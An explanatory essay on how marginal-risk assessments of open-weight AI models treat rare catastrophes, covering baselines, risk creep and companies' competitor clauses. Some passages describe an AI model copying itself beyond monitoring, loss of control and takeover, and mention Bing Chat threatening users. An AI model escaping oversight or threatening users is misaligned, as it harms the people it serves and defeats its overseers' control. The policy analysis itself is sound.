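# How Marginal-Risk Assessments of Open AI Models Handle Rare Catastrophic Outcomes

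## What a marginal-risk assessment is and why rare catastrophes test it

A marginal-risk assessment estimates how much extra harm would follow if a developer published an AI model's weights, compared with keeping them private. Governments, companies and researchers use these assessments to debate whether powerful models should be available for anyone to download. "Marginal" means "additional" here, as it does in economics, so a marginal risk can be enormous. Absolute risk is the total risk in the world after the release, from all sources. If the world is already full of dangerous AI, the absolute risk is high, but releasing one more dangerous model may add little to it.

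Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds to a given question. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most companies keep their best models closed, which means the weights stay on the company's servers and users send requests and get replies. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, though developers seldom publish the training data and code as well. Training a leading model costs far more than a university or small firm can afford, so open-weight models are often the only ones they can take apart or adapt as they like. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag six to twelve months behind the best closed ones.

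### What changes when the weights are public

The best-known version of the method is in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-five people at universities, companies and civil-society organisations wrote it, and several of those institutions publish or host open models. The paper starts from five properties that separate open-weight models, which it calls open foundation models, from closed ones.

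The most obvious effect of releasing a model's weights is broader access. A licence can exclude children or forbid some uses, but the developer has little means of enforcing it. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, for example, leaked online in March 2023. Some practical barriers remain, mainly skill and the price of hardware.

Users who have a model's weights can also customize it by training it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. A hospital might do this to get better medical notes, and someone else might do it to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one capable team can remove the safeguards and republish the model, so other people don't need the skill to do it themselves. Some companies also allow fine-tuning of their closed models on their own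 terms, and people have used this to weaken safeguards too.

When a model runs locally, on the user's own machine, no data leaves the building, which banks and hospitals value. But nobody outside sees what the model does.

The fourth property is that the developer cannot recall the model. A platform can take the files down, but existing copies survive and people can pass them on directly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the developer's options after release as "lost permanently".

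Finally, monitoring of open-weight models is weak. A company that runs a closed model can look for patterns of abuse and shut accounts. The developer of an open-weight model does not, by default, see how people use it, although firms that host open models for paying customers can do some monitoring.

The benefits of openness come from these same properties, so Kapoor and colleagues do not treat the list as a case for or against release. Wide access and weak monitoring raise the rate of ordinary fraud, but the police and banks can respond as it climbs. The same conditions also increase the number of people who can attempt a catastrophe that needs only one success, and the response may come after the catastrophe has happened.

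### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues take the structure of their assessment from threat modelling, a computer security practice in which analysts write down who might attack a system, by what route and against which defences. The assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps. The example here is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes to a particular person, using details of that person's job or life, to get a password or a payment. The figures below are invented, for an imaginary country.

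The assessor first identifies the threat by naming the misuse, describing how someone would carry it out, and specifying who would do it and with what resources. In this example, small criminal gangs with ordinary computers would use a downloaded model to write convincing emails to bank customers. A state intelligence service would work differently, so it needs a separate assessment.

The second step is to estimate existing risk, meaning the harm that happens without the open model. Suppose gangs already send 10 million such emails a year and commit 100,000 thefts of $2,000 each, for a total of $200 million a year.

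Third, the assessor looks at existing defences, both technical and legal. In the imaginary country, filters stop nine in ten emails, so 1 million reach an inbox, and one in ten of those succeeds. A filter that checks the sender and the link works about as well whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

The assessor asks for evidence of marginal risk only at the fourth step. Showing that the model writes good phishing emails is not enough. Kapoor and colleagues found that a 2023 paper by Hazell on this scam left out existing defences and the marginal comparison. If the evidence is that gangs with the model send 15% more email at the same success rate, the marginal risk is 15,000 extra thefts, or $30 million. This estimate also depends on what gangs could do without the published weights. The text of a phishing email is usually harmless and the link does the harm, so a closed chatbot might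 write the same email without anyone noticing. If gangs could get their emails that way, publishing the weights would add less than $30 million, and perhaps nothing.

The fifth step, ease of defence, covers measures that could be added later. Banks could start phoning customers before large transfers, and defenders can also use open models, for instance to build better detectors. If new measures stop a third of the extra thefts, 10,000 remain, and the extra loss falls to $20 million.

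The sixth step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. The estimate above assumes that machine-written emails fool people no more often than human-written ones. If the success rate rose from 10% to 11%, the extra loss before new defences would be $53 million instead of $30 million. The assessor should also say how fast models are improving and how quickly criminals adapt.

This procedure is workable for spear phishing because the thefts are counted every year. It is harder to apply to an engineered pandemic. There is no annual count to use at the second step, so the estimate of existing risk is itself a judgement. At the fourth step, the assessor has no cases to compare and must rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of whether a novice does better at a laboratory task with the model's help. The assessment then depends mostly on the sixth step, which has the fewest rules for how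 to do it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of analysis will have to supplement theirs.

### How the idea entered official reports

Its publication date, February 2024, helped the Kapoor paper. In October 2023 an executive order had told the US Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which asked the public for comments. Organisations that often disagree recommended a marginal analysis, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on pandemics, also recommended one and cited the paper.

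NTIA adopted the idea and made it stricter. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater with large AI models than with other technology, and greater with future releases than with the weights already in circulation. The agency added that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the findings that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA called putting numbers on marginal risks "extremely difficult". On 30 July 2024 NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models and not mandate restrictions on them.

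The *International AI Safety Report* is a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies. Its first edition, in January 2025, described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. It added that someone must first set a level of tolerable risk, because otherwise a long series of small increases could end in a very dangerous release that no single assessment had flagged.

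A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was more cautious. It describes marginal risk as "one approach" that is "complex in practice", and notes that small increases over time can add up to a large one. Its key messages on open-weight models no longer mention the consensus. This looks more like qualification than rejection, since Kapoor and Bommasani are both in the writing group, but a policymaker who read only the 2025 edition would think the method better established than one who read only the 2026 edition.

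In 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cited the Kapoor paper for the view that nobody yet knows how much risk open weights add over closed ones. Tse and Galeev's framework, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the same year with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, keeps the marginal comparison and adds a worst-case analysis. In that analysis, testers fine-tune the model for harm before release to see what it can do. More than two years after NTIA endorsed marginal-risk assessment, most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with a baseline, according to Tse and colleagues.

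### Equal sums, unequal evidence

Kapoor and colleagues stop at a structured judgement and give no formula. Others want figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' published safety policies, holds that developers should explicitly estimate both the probability and the size of harm for each route to it, and finds little detail on how they do so. The usual way to combine the two is an expected loss: multiply the probability of each outcome by its size and add up the results. The marginal version uses the change in probability:

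ΔL = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × sᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i in a given year if the developer releases the weights, qᵢ is its probability in the comparison world, and sᵢ is its size, in deaths or dollars. ΔL is the marginal expected loss. For an outcome that happens many times a year, pᵢ and qᵢ are expected numbers of cases instead of probabilities. A term can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers.

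The calculation gives common harms no extra weight. Compare the phishing example after new defences with an engineered pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the yearly chance of that pandemic is one in 1,000 without the release, and that the release raises it by two in a million.

| | Spear phishing | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one event | $2,000 | $10 trillion |
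| Expected events a year without the release | 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Expected events a year with the release | 110,000 | 0.001002 |
| Marginal expected loss a year | $20 million | $20 million |
| Chance of at least one event in ten years after release | Practically certain | About 1% |

The two harms deserve equal weight in the sum, but the extra thefts would be much easier to observe. If thefts are independent of one another, chance alone moves the yearly total by a few hundred, so 10,000 more would stand out within a year. It would be harder to tell whether the model caused them, since other things change in a year too. The pandemic would almost certainly not occur that year, with or without the release.

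If the release instead raised the yearly chance of the pandemic from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, the marginal expected loss would be $20 billion a year, a thousand times the phishing figure. The chance of ten years without a pandemic would then be 97%, against 99% without the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. Such an absence is evidence, but very weak. In this example, ten years without a pandemic would cut the odds that the release was dangerous by only about 2%.

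The formula also shows how small an increase in risk must be before an assessor can ignore it. Suppose the assessor ignores any marginal expected loss under $1 million a year. That means ignoring fewer than 500 extra $2,000 thefts a year, but ignoring an increase in the probability of a $10 trillion pandemic only if it is smaller than one in 10 million a year. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people discuss risk in public, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it, and criticizes well-qualified commentators on AI for forgetting this. No trial with a few dozen volunteers can detect or rule out a change of one in 10 million, so an assessor who reports "no evidence of marginal risk" after such a trial may be describing its results correctly without having learned anything about the term that dominates the sum.

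Critics of marginal-risk assessment argue that a method that requires demonstrated differences will count thefts but miss a pandemic, because only the thefts leave a record. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes the criticism more bluntly, using the example of a laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic and excuses itself because another laboratory is just as careless.

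Defenders of marginal-risk assessment reply that the comparison can include a pandemic like any other harm, once someone has described how the release would make it more likely. Kapoor and colleagues treat an incomplete study as a gap for researchers to fill, not as proof that a model is safe, and the last step of their assessment is to state what is still unknown. NTIA argues that without the comparison, governments could restrict open models more harshly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

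## Deciding which harms the assessment covers

Someone has to list the harms to be assessed before the six steps can begin. A harm left off the list adds nothing to the final sum, however large it might be. So a first way to test the charge that marginal-risk assessment neglects rare catastrophes is to look at which harms the 2024 paper lists and how it uses that list.

### Seven harms and two verdicts

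Kapoor and colleagues searched the literature for harms that writers had tied specifically to open models. They settled on seven: spear phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological attacks, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of real people made without their consent, and images of child sexual abuse. For each harm they picked one earlier study that discussed openness, and marked whether it dealt with each of the six steps clearly, partly or not at all. Six of the seven studies were incomplete. These are the marks for the two steps that matter most when a harm is rare:

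| Harm | Evidence of marginal risk | Uncertainties and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | None | None |
| Cyberattacks (malware) | None | None |
| Disinformation | None | Clear |
| Biological attacks | None | None |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Clear |
| Sexual images without consent | Partial | None |
| Child sexual abuse images | Clear | Clear |

The list includes pandemics, and the marking does not favour common harms, since the studies of phishing, malware and disinformation have the same gap under marginal risk as the study of biological attacks. But the only study with full marks depends on counting. Thiel and colleagues examined forums where people share abuse images and found that less than 1% of the material was photorealistic and computer-generated. This gave them a starting count, which pandemics lack.

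The biological study, by Gopal and colleagues at MIT, argued in 2023 that people without training could obtain and make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. It left four of the six steps blank, more than any other study. Kapoor and colleagues objected that it did not describe what a lone attacker could do without a model, made no comparison with information on the internet, and gave no evidence that the safeguards on closed models work. It also overlooked existing controls on buying raw materials and DNA synthesis machines. Accounting for the help the internet already gives would reduce the estimate of marginal risk, but Kapoor and colleagues also faulted the study for not asking whether someone could fine-tune a current model to help cause a novel pandemic, which would increase it.

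That is fair marking, but none of the six steps measures how bad the worst case would be, so a blank for phishing and a blank for a pandemic look the same in the table.

Kapoor and colleagues also put two harms through all six steps, and neither was a rare catastrophe. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and an earlier Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. Open image models added to the risk because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, people with no expertise could then use the fine-tuned models, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop. Real incidents had already harmed people, and good defences seemed hard to find.

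Kapoor and colleagues' other case was automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find security holes in other software. They judged the marginal risk low. Attackers had used such tools for years, but so had defenders, who have better access to their own systems and can patch them. Keeping a model closed might not help much either, since looking for holes is also legitimate work and a provider may not be able to tell an attacker from a security engineer. They also knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used an open model to find vulnerabilities.

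Kapoor and colleagues' verdict of low marginal risk assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved, and they said they were describing the models of early 2024. In 2026, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that AI systems had become very good at hacking, "maybe superhuman", and that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anyone citing the verdict now needs to recheck its assumption.

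Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge what their framework leaves out. Their definition of marginal risk covers intentional misuse, which excludes accidents. In a footnote, they set aside as speculative the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power. The framework does not account for "unknown unknowns", meaning risks that nobody has thought of yet. It offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it does not count what society loses when a model stays closed. For these reasons, they do not present it as a complete guide to release decisions. A policymaker who treated the seven harms as the whole risk would miss some of the largest outcomes in the debate.

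### From "no evidence" to "low risk"

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish missing findings from reassuring ones, and do not call a study flawed merely for being incomplete. In replies to readers of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they agreed that the risk "should be proactively assessed". When one reader objected that Hazell's phishing study had shown that models help scammers work at scale, Kapoor and colleagues pointed to the gaps they had marked and said they made no claim about whether machine-written emails fool more people.

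Others have worded their conclusions less carefully. OpenAI told NTIA that its study of GPT-4 as an aid to making biological threats had found "no significant marginal risk". "No significant" could mean that the extra risk is too small to matter or that the study was too small to detect it. NTIA wrote flatly in its *Public Safety* chapter that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks relative to the internet. Uplift is the gain in a person's chance of completing a task when given the model. The chapter also warns that future models may differ and calls for more research, but the claim about current models is easier to quote.

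GitHub, which hosts open-source software, argued in a comment quoted by NTIA, the agency that received it, that the available evidence of marginal risk "does not substantiate government restrictions". Evidence could be lacking even for a very dangerous model if nobody had run the right tests.

The difference between the two findings matters more because they mostly lead to the same decision in the 2024 paper. Kapoor and colleagues advise policymakers to consider further interventions only after research has reduced the uncertainty about a misuse, and only if the marginal risk is large enough to warrant concern. They want governments to fund that research in the meantime, but until it is done, a risk that nobody has measured is treated the same as one measured and found small. That wait might be short for phishing, but for an engineered pandemic it might last until the pandemic happens. The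 charge of bias is strongest against this rule for what to do while the evidence is missing.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that works on the risk of losing control of advanced AI, proposed the opposite rule. In its comment to NTIA, MIRI (2024) argued that a developer should release weights only when it can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm. For misuse, the developer would have to show that the model does not meaningfully help people with dangerous tasks, even with every feasible enhancement. MIRI thought that the models of the time probably posed no catastrophic risk. The rule has drawbacks, since a developer can seldom prove that a model is harmless, and MIRI concedes that outside researchers need access to models to do safety work.

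Critics have seldom accused the Kapoor framework by name of favouring frequent harms over rare catastrophes. MIRI comes closest. It links to the framework paper's web page while arguing that there is no rigorous way to weigh the costs and benefits of open weights, and adds that it has no confidence that anyone has properly considered the range of risks. But it does not say that the framework favours frequent harms. *marginal risk is bs* does not name the framework and says its writer does not know where the idea of marginal risk came from. The fullest argument that evidence requirements filter out new kinds of disaster is not directed at the framework.

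### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models. Several members of Congress opposed it, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of such harm, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same month as the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. Seven of them had also worked on the 2024 framework.

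Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that evidence does not accumulate evenly. Researchers study what they can measure, and they can't measure a harm that has never happened. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore act on familiar harms and overlook new ones. Casper and colleagues also think that waiting limits the evidence, because companies have little reason to publish what goes wrong. They cite Microsoft's Bing Chat chatbot, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

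Their example of an unprecedented disaster is the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. The good record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Nine successful flights were weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would still complete nine flights 39% of the time. But engineers' warnings about the shuttle were evidence of danger before the accident, and the flight record did not refute them.

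Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. Process rules include requirements to register large models, commission outside risk assessments and report incidents. They argue that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

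Bommasani and colleagues asked for more than their critics' summary suggests. Their list of risks to study includes biological risks and "extreme risks", and they recommend a marginal analysis for all of them. They want early-warning systems that test models for dangerous abilities before release, so that society has time to respond before a disaster. They also propose a blueprint that matches conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses agreed in advance. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is could still agree on what to do if a model passes a given test. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that this closely resembles the "if-then" commitments that people worried about catastrophic risk had already developed.

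This answers much of the criticism if the blueprint's conditions are capabilities. If they are demonstrated harms, a government would still have to wait for the first catastrophe before acting. Bommasani and colleagues mention both kinds and do not say which should apply to which risk. Casper and colleagues object, somewhat fairly, that the plan's milestones are too vague to tell when they have been met. One milestone is research on the marginal risk of AI for each kind of harm, and Casper and colleagues point out that any forecast of future marginal risk will be partly speculative.

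*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a group convened after the veto, came closer to settling what counts as evidence. Its definition covers prediction, modelling and simulation as well as observed harms, so an assessor can have evidence about a pandemic that has not happened.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the framework, are more sceptical. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they write that estimating the probability of risk from AI with human-level general abilities "is not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions. They have a point about false precision, but leaving an outcome out of a sum has the same effect as setting its probability to zero, and no data support that figure either.

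Some people would delay restrictions because they expect a warning first. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm a16z, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. He does not explain how a government could understand the risk of an event that has no precedent. Alexander, who takes catastrophic risk far more seriously, offers an answer, at least for bioterrorism. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. Most bioterrorists fail, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He therefore thinks the first AI-assisted attack would probably kill a few people, and the government would then panic and act.

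The median number of deaths per attack is the wrong basis for reassurance. If 99 attacks kill nobody and one kills a million people, the median is zero and the average is 10,000. The better part of the argument is that small disasters will come first, but Alexander acknowledges its main weakness, which is that attacks are so rare and progress so fast that there may be no attempt between the mild stage and the terrible one. Going from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly takes about nine doublings. If each takes four months and someone attempts an attack once every five years on average, there is a 55% chance that those three years pass without a warning. Alexander also expects AI to make attacks more frequent, which would lower that chance, and thinks that hacking alone will alarm governments enough. Either might happen. An assessor who relies on a warning should state the assumed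 rate of attempts, because the argument depends on it.

### What later frameworks left out

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta started by naming catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. It then described scenarios that could lead to them and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. If it would, and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta was to stop development. If the model gave significant help but did not make the scenario possible, Meta was to hold back its release.

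Working backwards from outcomes keeps a pandemic on the list even though nobody has yet caused one with a model. The word "uniquely" could still exclude it. If a rival's published model could already guide a novice through an attack, a second model that did so more cheaply would not be unique, yet it might double the number of people able to try. Meta's "significant help" category might cover that case, depending on how the company interprets "significant". Loss of control is outside the two areas the test covers.

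GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that a model's absolute risk is difficult to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend on context. This makes a comparative test attractive, but the difficulty remains in estimating the baseline risk. An assessor who learns that a model doubles the chance of an attack still needs to know what the chance was before.

The newer framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI in 2026 also omits loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it off their list, along with systemic risks, because they say there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes these risks worse than closed release does. They promise to add them if such evidence appears. Yet loss of control is among their red lines, the outcomes they treat as unacceptable, which they take from a companion framework. A developer following the text should therefore suspend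 the release of a model that crosses the loss-of-control line, but is not told to assess whether publishing the weights makes loss of control more likely.

The reasoning is circular, since an assessment is one of the main ways to produce the evidence that would put the harm on the list. The authors also didn't have to wait for an incident, because the international risk-management standard they cite, IEC/ISO 31010, accepts systematic expert review as well as reviews of evidence. Experts had already described how the harm could happen. In 2024, MIRI explained that a future model might copy itself to a place where nobody can monitor it, and that the large developers might learn to prevent this while smaller groups running published weights took fewer precautions. MIRI did not think that models at the time could do this.

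Even so, Tse and colleagues handled the exclusion better than most. They announced it, gave the reason and said what would reverse it, so critics can challenge their decision. Including the harm might not count against openness. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%. It says that open models probably reduce such larger risks by helping safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do, and that this probably outweighs the extra deaths from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Others will doubt both the number and the mechanism, but the example shows that leaving out the largest outcome can bias an assessment in either direction.

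### A rule for the list

A workable rule is to include an outcome if someone can describe how publishing the weights would make it more likely or more severe, and if the increase could be large enough to affect the decision. Assessors don't have to show that the harm has already happened. They can check whether the increase is large enough by multiplying the largest increase in probability that current knowledge cannot rule out by the size of the outcome.

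By this rule, the $10 trillion pandemic from the earlier example stays on the list until someone gives good reason to think that the extra yearly probability is below the cut-off of one in 10 million. An asteroid strike could be worse, but it does not belong on the list because nobody has described how publishing a language model would cause one.

The requirement for a route limits how far the size of a disaster can justify including a far-fetched story. The route has to be specific enough to fill in the first of the six steps, which covers who or what would cause the harm, by what means and with what resources. MIRI's account of a model copying itself barely meets this requirement, and "AI might do something terrible" does not. Listing a harm obliges the assessor to fill in its row but does not block a release. The assessor can write "we do not know", but would need an argument to write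 "low".

No rule can list harms that nobody has thought of yet, so assessors need to revisit the list from time to time. Tse and colleagues tell developers to repeat the affected safety tests after any material change in training data, training methods, tools, architecture or release method. These are also good times to review the list, because a new ability can create a route to harm that did not exist when the assessor first wrote the list.

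## Choosing what to compare the model with

A model's marginal risk depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack would be 0.3% without any AI, is 0.9% with the models people can already get, and will be 1.0% after one more release. The release adds 0.1 percentage points to the current risk, and leaves the total 0.7 points higher than it would be without AI. Both figures are correct, but if a developer publishes only the smaller one, readers won't see how much AI has raised the risk overall.

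*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers use a mixture of baselines. Most mature safety-critical industries instead keep a stable baseline and check whether the risk left after safeguards meets a set criterion.

### Five comparison worlds

One baseline is a world without AI, where an attacker has books, the internet and other people. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to quantify this baseline. The assessor breaks an attack into parameters, such as the chance that a given step succeeds, and estimates each one from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. The baseline does not rise as models improve, so the comparison counts everything that AI has added. But it is getting harder to test models against it, because most volunteers have used a chatbot and search engines now show AI-written answers.

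Marginal risk doesn't suit every harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favors it for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that AI creates, such as a system that escapes human control. Without AI, the chance of such an escape is zero, so its marginal risk equals its absolute risk.

A second option is to freeze the comparison at the technology of a certain year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this in one part of its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One danger threshold concerns models that could help a well-funded team build a new chemical or biological weapon, when a team with only the best AI models of 2023 would have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. Assessors can partly recreate the 2023 conditions, since many models from that year are still available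 to download. The choice of year is arbitrary, though, and other things have changed since then, such as the price of laboratory equipment.

Closed models with safeguards make a natural baseline for open-weight releases, because a developer who doesn't publish a model can usually still sell access to it. The estimated marginal risk depends on how well the assessor assumes the safeguards work, and ranges from large if they always hold to almost none if they always fail. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied gpt-oss, an open-weight model from their employer, OpenAI. For biology, they compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse requests, as an upper limit on what attackers could get by tricking o3. An upper limit is a cautious estimate for the new model but not for the baseline, because a stronger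 baseline makes the marginal risk look smaller.

The easiest comparison to carry out is with the developer's own previous model, since the developer has both models and can run the same tests on each. GovAI, a London research organisation, cites AISI's 2024 tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against its earlier version. This comparison works well for catching sudden jumps, but if the previous model was already dangerous, a slightly more capable successor will pass.

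Finally, the assessor can compare the model with what competitors already offer. This comes closest to asking what a developer needs to know on the day of release, which is what would change if it did not publish. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that the comparison can be valuable for a single model, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the total risk grow exponentially. It calls judging each open-weight release against the one before a "slippery slope".

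Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which type of baseline was meant. They ask developers to state the baseline, be more open about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Reducing the total risk is much harder than stating the baseline, because no developer controls what the others release.

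### Twelve releases that each add little

Under a post-AI baseline, which compares a model with what is already available, the small increases in risk that the *International AI Safety Report* warned about can add up even though every release passes its assessment. This is called risk creep. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 0.3%, and a rule accepts any release that adds at most 0.1 percentage points. If twelve models are released in turn, by one developer or several, and each adds exactly 0.1 points, all twelve pass and the yearly chance reaches 1.5%.

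| Release | Yearly chance afterwards | Added to what was already available | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Second | 0.5% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Third | 0.6% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Sixth | 0.9% | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Twelfth | 1.5% | 0.1 points | 1.2 points |

The rule allows all of them. The first and last figures are experts' estimates of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, without and with more capable AI, and the steps in between are invented. The chance of such an epidemic within ten years is about 3% if the yearly chance stays at 0.3%, and 14% if it stays at 1.5%.

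If the limit stays at 0.1 points but is measured from the original 0.3%, the first release passes and the second fails. A single model that added all 1.2 points at once would fail under both versions of the rule, so the moving baseline favours developers who add the same risk in smaller steps. David Scott Krueger makes this point in *marginal risk is bs*. (The post comes from the newsletter The Real AI, which Krueger links to from his own page. He also co-wrote the paper on evidence-based policy.) He adds that the risk rises faster when more companies contribute to it. If ten of them each raise it by 1% a month, the total goes up by about 10% a month.

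The effect of a limit also depends on whether it is set in percentage points or as a percentage of the existing risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A rule that let each release raise the existing risk by a tenth would at first be stricter than the rule in the table, allowing the first model to add only 0.03 points. But the allowance would grow with the risk. The yearly chance would pass 1.5% at the seventeenth release, and that release alone would add almost 0.14 points.

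Nobody can measure a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. Assessors work from test scores, and Wallace and colleagues report error margins several points wide on some of their tests. If twelve models in a row each scored two points higher than the one before, an assessor might fairly call each model comparable to its predecessor, even though the score would have risen by 24 points in total.

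A fixed baseline has its own problem. Suppose a developer ignores the rule and publishes a model that takes the yearly chance of a catastrophe straight to 1.5%. An assessor who compares the state of the world with the original 0.3% must then refuse every other model, even one that adds no risk, although refusing it would not bring the chance back down.

A regulator needs to measure both the risk a release adds and the total risk, because a small increase can be harmless or the latest of many. It could refuse any release that adds more than 0.1 percentage points and also set a ceiling on the total. With a ceiling of 0.5%, the third release in the table would fail. This rule is still awkward, because the first two developers would use up the whole allowance and the others would have a reason to hurry next time. The regulator would also have to decide what to do about models that are already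 public, since limits on new releases can't remove them.

### When a competitor sets the standard

Several companies have written the post-AI baseline into their own safety policies. In October 2025 GovAI examined what happens when a company uses a rival's weak safeguards to justify relaxing its own. It found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by then referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

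| Company | Version that GovAI read | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Might adjust security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
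| Meta | February 2025 | Counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considered the help a model gives beyond existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considered the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools |

The Anthropic and OpenAI clauses are the clearest. Amazon's wording may not refer to rivals' models, since "existing tools" could mean a search engine. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for their clauses. Anthropic argued that if a rival had already created the danger, its own addition to it would be "small". OpenAI argued that such a rival would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. GovAI suspects a commercial motive as well, because safeguards take money and time, though none of the companies gave that as a reason.

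To use such a clause honestly, a company must establish three things:

1. The rival's model has really crossed the danger threshold. Companies find this hard to judge even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections without having settled whether the model needed them.
2. The rival's safeguards are really weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and different techniques can work equally well. A company could also be biased towards thinking its own measures are better.
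3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. The company has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which measures it can drop.

The third is the hardest, because it can fail even when the two models have the same abilities. An attacker may not know that the rival's model is dangerous, or may find it hard to run, and GovAI notes that moving from a closed model to an open one can be particularly costly. Using both models together may also get an attacker further than using either alone. The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault puts more people in danger. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping control, having both nearly doubles the chance that at least one does.

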